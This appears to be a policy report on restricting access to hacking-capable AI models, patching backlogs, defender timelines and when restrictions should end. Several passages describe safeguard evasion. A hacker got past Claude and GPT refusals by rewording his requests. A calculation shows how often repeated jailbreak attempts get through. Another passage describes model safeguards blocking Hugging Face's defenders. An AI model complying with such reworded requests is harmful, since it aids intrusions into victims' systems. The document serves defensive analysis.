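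Foreign defenders are in a weaker position because their access depends partly on Washington. Ferren points out that this can also hurt the United States, whose bases in Japan rely on local power, water and communications. One security reason for caution is that a hostile government could force a local company to share its access. After June, partners abroad can make the same argument about American suppliers. Anthropic included organisations from more than 15 countries in its June expansion and says it is working with the US government to admit more, but the US still reviews access to the top tier.

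### Commercial advantage

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while many of their competitors didn't. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The developers gain too, because they can charge for their models' most dangerous capabilities while presenting the restriction as a safety measure. Anthropic also sells its own scanner, so it chooses which of its possible competitors get the same model.

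In Glasswing's defence, large security vendors protect thousands of customers, so giving them early access may be the quickest way to protect many systems. The advantage also shrank once Anthropic published criteria that a rival could meet. But the developer still judges the applications, so the conflict of interest remains. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually run such work. An outside body would also be well placed to hear appeals. Ferren adds that companies preparing to sell shares may become less willing to subsidise access, and wants the government to pay where security needs conflict with profit.

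The Stimson Center concedes that restricting Mythos may have been right at first, but it objects more broadly that temporary restrictions get people used to letting a few companies decide who may use powerful AI. A restriction with a stated end is less open to this objection than a tiered programme that the developer can extend to each new model.

### Dependence on one supplier

Within one week in June, users of Fable 5 learned that its developer had secretly weakened some answers, and then they lost all access to the model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

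Using more than one supplier helped less than it should have, because the government also held back OpenAI's newest model in June. Defenders with contracts at both companies had to fall back on older models from each. Those models were still good enough for much defensive work, and the interruption lasted only weeks, but an organisation handling a break-in can't wait that long.

Hugging Face faced a similar problem during its own breach, when the safeguards on leading American models kept its security team from using them. The team used GLM-5.2 instead, which it could run itself. Defenders can prepare for this by keeping a capable open-weight model installed and tested, even if they normally use a stronger closed one. The open-weight model won't match Mythos 5.2 at confirming difficult flaws, but no supplier or government can cut off access to it.

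## What defenders should do before the window closes

Defenders in Project Glasswing found flaws within weeks, but most of the flaws then waited for somebody to check them, report them or write a fix. A six-month plan therefore has to start with the people who fix and install software, and have them work on the most exposed systems first, because they won't get to everything.

### How many flaws have been fixed

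By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, the internet services company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those top two categories. Anthropic said it would hold back the details until the patches were widely installed. The fullest public record therefore comes from a separate effort, Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

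| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports itself, without an outside check, and only 1,862 came through the security firms. So as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer, though some were duplicates or bugs that maintainers wouldn't fix. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check and report flaws.

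The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 26,153 candidates and 421 patched flaws at the end of August. Over the next ten weeks, maintainers patched about 21 more a week, while the models added nearly 12,000 candidates. At that pace, patching the reported flaws still open in November would take about four years. It will probably take less time, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers ship unannounced, and some reports will turn out to be duplicates.

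In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, which were then 75 of the 530 reported.

Outsiders have questioned these numbers. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, thought there was "something fishy" in the May data and objected to Anthropic asking for trust instead of giving details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3% when maintainers rated the same flaws. With so many flaws rated high or critical, Claude's ratings are of little use for deciding what to fix first.

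Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the checked flaws are real, since Anthropic had withdrawn more entries from its public ledger than maintainers had fixed. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry also counts as withdrawn if somebody edits its details and a new entry replaces it. But the same page counts flaws as "real" even if they were already known or the maintainer declines to fix them. The 94% rate in November is therefore the share of checked reports that describe an existing bug, and the share worth a maintainer's time must be lower.

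Companies that fix their own code have done much better. In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found for that release. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic sells the product and didn't say how serious those flaws were, but its explanation for the speed is convincing. These companies were repairing their own software with paid staff and didn't have to go through a volunteer.

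### Six months for a software vendor

Mozilla is the best public example for vendors because its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the work in detail. Mozilla started well before it had the restricted model. In February Anthropic sent it a first batch of flaws, and after fixing them Mozilla built its own harness, a program that runs a model repeatedly and gives it tools. Each copy of the model searches one file and has to write a test that triggers the bug, which weeds out most false reports. Other parts of the system then remove duplicates, rate the bugs, and track each one until a fix ships.

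Mozilla built all this with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, and could swap in Mythos Preview when it arrived. A vendor that starts building only on the first day of the window could easily spend a month of it on infrastructure.

| Days | Work for a vendor |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Build the pipeline with a public model. List every supported product and version, and the outside code in each |
| 1–30 | Scan code that handles input from strangers, such as file readers, network services and login pages |
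| 15–100 | Fix the worst reachable flaws. Scan further only as fast as engineers clear the results |
| 100–128 | Start the last fixes that can ship before day 180 at ordinary speed |
| 128–180 | Get customers to install what has shipped. Scan again with the newest model, and check every code change from now on |

Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero, so a fix started on day 128 would, on average, be ready when the window closes on day 180. For software that customers install themselves, day 100 is a more useful cutoff, since a fix started then should still reach about two thirds of machines by day 180. Browsers update themselves, so their makers can keep starting fixes for about another month.

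Fixing flaws before the window closes takes a lot of people. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. A vendor that expects the same engineers to deliver their usual features will probably end up with a long list of known, unfixed flaws.

Mozilla saved some effort on triage by rating bugs without building exploits for them. If a bug corrupts memory in certain ways and ordinary browsing can trigger it, Mozilla rates it high severity and fixes it. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. This cautious rule suits a browser with a large team, but a smaller vendor can't treat two thirds of its findings as urgent. It should first check whether a stranger can reach the faulty code, then have the restricted model try to build exploits for the flaws that pass. Exploit writing is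 also the skill that outsiders with public models mostly lack, so a recipient should use its access for that work.

Some fixes remove a whole family of flaws. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the browser to freeze these templates by default. The logs of its later AI scans showed many attempts to escape by the same route, all of which failed. Memory-safe languages such as Rust similarly stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it owns. Most of the flaws Anthropic has published from its scans are memory errors of this kind.

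Anthropic lists rewriting old code in such languages among the defensive uses of Mythos Preview. Six months is too short to convert a large product, but it may be enough for one exposed component, such as the part that opens image files.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A vendor that finds more flaws also publishes more fixes, and attackers can read them. Epoch AI showed in October that an open-weight model could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had the update. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found, according to an article on the Russian site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*).

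Mozilla has already halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It has also gone back to keeping regression tests private until the patch ships. These tests check that a bug hasn't returned, and show an attacker how to trigger it. Any vendor with public code can do the same with its tests within days.

Taking over a browser usually requires at least two flaws, one to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out of it. Mozilla wants to schedule fixes so that the two kinds of flaw are never exposed at the same time. If fixes for the first kind are visible only in odd-numbered weeks and fixes for the second only in even-numbered weeks, an attacker who reads the public code learns about only one kind and has to find the other on their own, in code that Mozilla has already scanned.

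Staggering would make attacks harder but not impossible. Against the newest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 found the missing half of an attack itself, combining a public fix with a flaw that nobody had published. Staggering could also delay some fixes, although Bobby Holley of Mozilla wrote that the company doesn't want that. Mozilla hasn't set a date for the change.

Even the best-scanned code needs rescanning when a better model arrives. In November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more Firefox flaws and sent Mozilla suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). By then Mozilla had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. The 81 could mean that the supply of flaws is shrinking or that each generation of models finds a new set. It's hard to tell without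 knowing how much computing OpenAI used. Rescanning makes sense for vendors either way, since attackers will eventually have the newer model too.

### Six months for an open-source maintainer

A volunteer maintainer has to plan around a few hours a week. Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. If a volunteer works on serious flaws one at a time and each takes two weeks, they can fix about a dozen in the whole window. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

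The maintainer should therefore spend the first week controlling incoming reports. This means publishing a short security policy that gives a private address, defines what counts as a vulnerability in this project, and requires every report to include a test that triggers the bug, and preferably a proposed patch. Requiring a test helps most, because reporters usually can't write one for false alarms like those Mythos Preview raised about curl.

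In weeks two to four, the maintainer should line up help before the difficult reports arrive. Anthropic funds triage support through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched a similar scheme in June called Patch the Planet, according to Uren. Companies that depend on the library can also help, and the maintainer can reasonably ask them to provide an engineer instead of another bug report. Somebody besides the maintainer also needs to be able to publish a release.

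From the second month to the end of the fourth, defenders should fix flaws, starting with those that outsiders can reach. Deleting code often takes less time than repairing it. Many of the flaws in Anthropic's published list are in code that reads old or unusual formats, such as a decades-old drawing format in LibreOffice or a library-catalogue protocol in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. If few people use a format, the maintainer can switch it off by default in an afternoon. This protects most users even from undiscovered flaws in that code, and the few who need the format can turn it back on.

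In the fifth month the maintainer should release the fixes that are ready, copy them into older supported versions, and warn the Linux distributors and companies that bundle the code. In the sixth month the maintainer should publish an end date for old versions that won't get fixes. A maintainer who can no longer keep a project going should say so and name an alternative, so that companies have time to move off it.

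The people who send reports can do as much for maintainers as the maintainers can do for themselves. Anthropic has a backlog of confirmed flaws it hasn't reported, partly because sending them all at once would overwhelm the recipients. But waiting can waste people's time. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that the projects had already patched before Anthropic reported them. In July the US government announced a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. It would help volunteers most by merging duplicates and attaching tested patches before sending them anything. If it mainly collects reports, it will add to their workload.

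### Six months for an organisation that installs other people's software

Hospitals, councils and most companies write little of the software they use. They can't fix its flaws, and most of them will never use the restricted model directly. They should use the window to get faster at installing fixes and to limit the damage from flaws that have no fix.

| Days | Work for an organisation that only installs software |
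|---|---|
| 1–30 | List every machine, its owner and its software. Scan from outside to see what strangers can reach |
| 15–45 | Take management pages and unused services off the internet. Turn on automatic updates wherever a failure would be tolerable |
| 30–75 | Move administrators, then everyone else, to phishing-resistant logins |
| 45–120 | Put equipment that can't be patched on separate networks. Rehearse rebuilding key systems from offline backups |
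| 90–150 | Pay a tester with access to a strong model to attack the network, and fix what they find |
| 150–180 | Disconnect or replace what is still exposed. Run an emergency patch drill |

The inventory comes first because the later steps depend on it, but it is hard to compile. For example, Brotli, a widely used compression component, had a serious flaw in October. Some products use the operating system's copy and others include their own, so updating the operating system fixes only some of them. An organisation that doesn't know which of its products contain Brotli has to ask each supplier.

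The drill should aim to update every internet-facing machine within two or three days. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Monthly updates are too slow for those machines, though they may be fine for an internal printer server.

The number of fixes has also risen sharply. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft ships most of its fixes in combined updates, so installing them takes little extra work, but a security team that reads and ranks every advisory by hand will not keep up. It should install the combined update everywhere by default and focus on the few machines where an update might break something.

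The UK government has tried the testing step on its own systems. By June 2026 it had found more than 400 flaws at hackathons, short events where departments tested their systems with frontier models, and had patched hundreds of them (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). By December the trial had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, or about 70 per department, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). The trial shows that organisations whose main business isn't software can find many flaws this way. How much safer the departments are can't be worked out from the total, because it depends on how many of the flaws they have fixed and how many an outsider could have reached.

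### Black October

In late October 2026 a run of critical disclosures gave organisations an unplanned test of all this. People online called it Black October. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* (2026), an article on Chuck Davis's security blog, sorts out what is known about several of the events:

- **Brotli.** A specially made compressed file can corrupt memory and may let an attacker run code. Microsoft issued emergency updates for its .NET software, and on 27 October CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are using.
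- **PHP2Shell.** Two flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, let strangers run code on some servers. Amazon's decoy machines recorded attempts from 17 October, four days before the flaws became public.
- **VMware.** One advisory rated critical covered several flaws with severity scores from 9.8 down to 2.7. Its maker, Broadcom, knew of no attacks using any of them when it published.

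The security firm Dream traced a campaign in which an attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and the server that managed them. Three of the systems belonged to an environment affiliated with the US government. The attacker reportedly started from a management page that was open to the internet. An organisation that had taken its management pages offline by day 45 would have closed that route before anyone had heard of PHP2Shell and before a patch existed.

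None of these facts shows that AI found the flaws or wrote the attacks. The timing fits, since Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August. But defenders had also been scanning code with strong models for months, and successful scanning would produce the same wave of disclosures followed by patches. Attacks that begin before disclosure, as with PHP2Shell, are better evidence that attackers found the flaws before defenders did, though attackers were doing that long before they had language models.

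Stronger evidence of AI use comes from attackers' own files. Uren describes a report by the research group OALABS, which obtained the working folder of a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions, and the models researched exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected data. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request. Neither model was open-weight, but Uren thinks the hacker could now get the same automation from an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6. Removing exposed services and strengthening logins would have made his work harder, whichever model he used.

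Black October also partly changed one prominent sceptic's mind. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. He expected more incidents, but thought it would look like existing trends speeding up. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without visible disaster, which seemed to support his view.

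On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was probably the wrong word. He now expects the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He notes that so far the trouble has mostly hit companies that run large digital services, and public infrastructure hasn't gone down. He gives little weight to the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, since that industry had a long history of large thefts before AI.

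Lambert's reconsideration is reasonable, but it leaves many questions open. Two months is a short time to judge a model's effects, and attackers who succeed often stay hidden for longer than that. Defenders had also been using stronger models for several months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so its mild effects don't show what would have happened if everyone had got access to Mythos Preview in April.

Lambert also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the October wave strained incident responders, the specialists companies call after a break-in. He takes this as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but a small organisation that first looks for help during such a wave will be among the last to get it. Signing a contract with a response firm therefore belongs in the first two months of the plan, along with the backups.

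Davis also complains that when warnings call every flaw an emergency, defenders can't use the word to decide what to fix first. A critical flaw on an isolated test machine can wait until after a medium-severity one is fixed on an internet-facing login server that is already under attack. Many of the alarming totals that month counted every installation of a product, including patched machines and ones that no attacker could reach.

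### What the official advice adds

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action in June, warning that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren takes the call as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. He concludes that governments should put less effort into export bans and mandatory guardrails, and more into securing their own and private systems.

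Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, went further in December after an AI model broke into a hardened test network on every run. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses all organisations, including those that have never seen themselves as targets. The agency considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* by the IT company fromIT. None of the NCSC's advice is new, but the agency wants organisations to act on it faster.

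The plan for installers above is mostly the same advice with dates added. Anthropic's May recommendations also match it: secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs. These measures help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Logs deserve more attention than they usually get, because the AI models that beat the test network faced no human defenders. A security team that watches its logs can still catch an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw.

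Vendors and maintainers have to rank the flaws a restricted model has just found by whether strangers can reach them. This departs from the official practice of using CISA's list of exploited flaws to decide what to fix first. The list doesn't cover the new flaws, because attackers aren't using them yet, and anyone who waits for it loses the head start the window was meant to provide. It is still an excellent guide to the old flaws that an organisation hasn't patched.

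Government advice also sets no deadline, which makes sense for organisations without early access to a restricted model. For those with access it's a weakness, because without a deadline they tend to spend their time finding flaws, which is easy, at the expense of the slower work of getting fixes installed.

### Signs that the window is being used

By Commey's test, a window helps only if protection is in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The number of flaws found or catalogued is therefore a poor indicator of whether a window helped. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) points out that vendors don't have to catalogue flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla used to group such flaws, and in Firefox 150 three group entries covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each, so the same bugs would produce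 316 entries today.

Some better indicators already have public figures:

| Indicator | Latest figure | What progress would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 12% in Anthropic's open-source scans | Rising each month |
| New patches compared with new candidates | About 21 against 1,200 a week, August to November | Patches catching up |
| Agreement on severity | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% | The two figures converging |
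| New flaws that a stronger model finds in scanned code | 81 in Firefox | Falling, for the same spending on computing |

The remaining indicators have to come from the recipients. As a condition of access, a developer could ask each one for the number of days from its first login to the first fix installed on users' machines, the share of machines that have each fix after 30 days, and the number of confirmed flaws it hasn't started fixing. Organisations that only install software can count their management pages visible from the internet and time how long they take to restore a key system from backup. They should also check a sample of fixes, since the totals don't distinguish incomplete patches from complete ones.

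The most telling indicator would be the number of attacks that use a flaw defenders had already found but not yet fixed. Anthropic's ledger makes part of this measurable. Anthropic publishes a dated hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If a flaw exploited in a future Black October appears in the ledger with a date months before the first attack, the restricted model found it early enough, but the people downstream did not act in time. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, compared with nearly 38,000 candidates, so for now it would miss most such cases.

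## Deciding when the restriction should end

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported from its open-source scans. Two days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on the British institute AISI's simulated networks. That week, a developer that had promised to wait until defenders were ready would have had to keep its restriction, while one that had promised to stop once open-weight models caught up would have had to lift it. Anthropic had made neither promise. The only condition it stated in April for lifting its restriction was that its own safeguards be good enough, and it judged that itself.

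### Four possible triggers

A fixed date is the simplest way to end a capability embargo. Maintainers without access to the model can plan around it, and nobody has to decide on the day whether to lift the restriction. But the developer has to guess months ahead how fast open-weight models will improve. It can also meet the date and still defeat its purpose by restricting each new model in turn. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 by December, and gave the newest one to vetted users each time. If every model gets its own six-month embargo, the capability that prompted the first restriction may never reach the public. The date therefore has to apply to the capability, including in later models.

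The second option is to end the restriction when a comparable open-weight model appears. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window" and asks governments to equip defenders before offensive capabilities become widely available. That implies this kind of ending, but OpenAI doesn't name a test for it, and the choice of test largely determines the date. A developer that is losing sales can choose a test on which every strong model scores near the maximum, then claim that the models are comparable. ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, has become such a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. A developer that profits from exclusive access can choose a test on which its own model is unusually strong. Open-weight developers can also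 influence the result, by training for the benchmark or by trimming their models, as Moonshot did. An outside body should therefore judge whether the models are comparable, and AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have the most experience.

Ending the restriction once defenders have proved they are ready would fit its purpose best, but that proof may never come. If Anthropic had promised to wait until maintainers had patched half of the flaws reported by November, the wait would have lasted another 21 months at the autumn's pace of about 21 patches a week. The people supplying the evidence also have a stake in the decision. Recipients write the progress reports, and they have an advantage over competitors for as long as the restriction lasts. A developer in a hurry could count easy patches as proof that defenders are ready. An outside judge would need to see lists of unfixed flaws, so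 it would probably have to be a government agency or an auditor sworn to secrecy.

Finally, a developer could end the restriction once there is evidence that attackers have the capability. Software security has a precedent: Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both allow vendors only about a week when attackers are already using a flaw. But the traces an exploit leaves on a victim's machine usually don't show whether a model helped write it. Nobody could show whether AI was behind the attacks of October 2026. The evidence may also concern only one intelligence service with stolen weights, in which case lifting the restriction would give the capability to thousands of amateurs. A developer that wants to sell could blame AI for an ordinary break-in, and a government could withhold evidence it has. National cybersecurity agencies are the most likely to judge the evidence because they see the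 most incidents, though in June the American government responded to reports of unauthorised access by tightening access for everyone.

### The case for stopping at parity

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren says open-weight models were already speeding up skilled attackers in June, before any such model matched Mythos Preview. Uren adds that a model can't distinguish criminals from professional testers, because they make the same requests and differ only in intent, which criminals lie about. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 running on a desk at home.

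Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually get capable models and ignore any rules about them, so it matters most whether defenders have them too. Williamson thinks restrictions at best delay attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. The example is the breach at Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model caused during a security test. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model because of the safeguards on closed ones.

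This example shows safeguards getting in a defender's way, but it is weak evidence for ending a restriction once an open-weight model matches the restricted one. Defenders can download an open-weight model as easily as attackers can, and Hugging Face did. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can do everything the restricted model can, a hospital's security contractor can use it too and loses little from the restriction. If it can't, the restriction is still keeping some capabilities from attackers.

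The argument for ending the restriction once open-weight models match the restricted one needs a reason why open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. One reason is that criminals can use them without legal approval. Williamson complains that Washington discourages the use of open models, and last summer some American officials suggested restrictions on Chinese ones. A bank's security team may therefore have access to the weights but lack permission to run them. Volunteer maintainers may be allowed to run them but won't rent the specialised hardware required. After parity, the restriction mostly harms defenders who can't use open models for reasons like these, especially the most law-abiding.

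Ending the restriction also removes the commercial advantage of the chosen recipients, which is hard to defend once criminals can download the same ability.

### The case against

Models with similar benchmark scores may not be equally useful. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it typically matched or slightly trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests that developers of the major closed models report, but Import AI noticed some brittleness. K3 then fell well short of the best American models in the British and American hacking tests. A developer that had tied its restriction to general benchmarks might have lifted it in July, when attackers still had nothing close to the restricted capability.

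Price and convenience are weaker arguments for keeping a restriction than they were. Careless amateurs do use whatever is easiest. One hacker, whose files the research group OALABS studied, edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from, and he used two hosted commercial models. But open-weight models can be just as convenient. Moonshot sells online access to K3.1 Pro, which AISI found refused none of the hacking tasks. Convenience now protects mainly against people who have never heard of the alternatives, and there will be fewer of them each month.

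Monitoring is a better reason. The developer of a hosted model can see a suspicious pattern across many requests, close the account and warn the victims. Nobody monitors the requests to a downloaded model. Monitoring barely slowed the hacker in the OALABS case, but safeguards have improved since. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every rewording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would still succeed within ten tries about 59% of the time. But each failed try on a hosted model is also a chance to get caught.

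The most serious objection is that if every restriction lapses when someone publishes a comparable model, the least careful developer decides when restrictions end for all the others. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, for instance, would have made no difference, because DeepSeek's release would have ended the restrictions anyway.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for safeguards in general. It notes that an airline couldn't persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. An AI company that wants to relax its safeguards has to show that its rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would add no meaningful risk. Companies have trouble measuring the capabilities of their own models, let alone a competitor's, and rivals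 keep some of their safeguards secret. If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards, it may weaken its own without justification.

Even if each company judges its own risk accurately, the combined result can be bad. The end of one company's restriction may trigger the end of several others at once. Or each company may accept a small increase in risk because the rest of the industry is already nearly as risky. If each step raises the total risk by 10%, it more than doubles after eight steps. Williams and colleagues also note that attackers can combine two models with different strengths, and that some harms grow with the number of users, so a popular product can add risk even when a similar model is already public.

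In 2025 OpenAI decided that it could publish the weights of its gpt-oss model because the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI had tested its model seriously, by fine-tuning it to be malicious, but its release then raised the baseline for the next company.

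For hacking, these objections don't justify keeping a restriction indefinitely. They are good reasons not to lift one automatically, and not to drop every safeguard along with the access limit. (For biological capabilities, where defenders gain much less from wide access, they carry more weight.)

### What the companies' frameworks allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. The current frameworks of the three leading American developers differ a good deal:

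| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hacking one of the framework's risk thresholds? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What can a rival's release change? | The safeguards OpenAI requires | Whether Google finds the remaining risk acceptable | The case for going ahead despite high risk across the industry |
| Must the company tell the public? | Yes | Not as a condition of this step | Yes, in a published risk report |
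| Must it stay safer than the rival? | Yes | No | Only in certain situations |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership; the board can reverse it | Google's internal governance | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and a trust if the comparison plays a major role |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause, which says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it might do so if the rival's model is closed. If the model is open-weight, users can strip out its safeguards, so OpenAI could satisfy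 the condition with a single filter. The real limit is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser rule. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, Google may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework doesn't set a standard for confirming this or require Google to keep its safeguards stronger than those of rival models.

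Anthropic's position has changed the most. An October 2024 version of its policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops the promise to meet a fixed safety standard whatever others do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi takes the change to mean that the company no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. That is mostly fair, although Anthropic must now publish its reasoning and admit when the absolute risk is high.

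Anthropic and its critics both worry that careless developers can end up determining how much risk everyone faces. Critics conclude that companies shouldn't relax just because a rival has, while Anthropic concludes that it wouldn't help to stop alone.

The new policy also contains something close to an expiry trigger. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as needed to contain the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges when that lead has ended. This commitment doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, because hacking isn't one of the policy's thresholds. None of the three companies defines "comparable" or "similarly capable" by naming a test and a score.

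### Reviewing open-weight models before release

Governments could try to influence the arrival of a comparable open-weight model, which the discussion so far has treated as something that simply happens. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the American government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights is no reason to excuse it from tests that a closed model has to pass, that Congress should eventually make the reviews mandatory for both kinds, and that the government should ban models that fail.

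MacCarthy argues that a ban can still limit access to a model after people have copied its weights, because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models underground without eliminating them, as laws against guns and stolen credit cards do. For developers and customers abroad, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China and proposes making access to the American market depend on passing the review.

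The gun comparison is weak, because one leaked copy of the weights can be copied a million times for free. A ban after publication would also take the model from law-abiding defenders while criminals kept it, which is the imbalance Uren and Williamson fear. Review before publication is much more promising. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in the eleven days between its announcement and the planned publication of its weights. Eleven days is too short to fix much but long enough to warn defenders. If such reviews became routine, a developer with a restricted model would learn in advance when parity was coming and could open access to defenders by that day.

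A review can do little more than that unless Chinese developers agree to wait when they fail one. Until they do, a developer should plan as if the weights will become public.

### Opening access but keeping the filters

A developer can partly lift a restriction by opening the model to more people while still monitoring them and blocking clear misuse. Anthropic did this in June with Fable 5, and OpenAI did it in September with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking. Anyone could use Astra, but OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". This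 condition has no date or test, and OpenAI alone decides when it is met.

As launch safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse, ran classifiers over its activity, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It warned that these safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately intended. They also cost money. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own training and testing takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Monitoring customers may take more or less.

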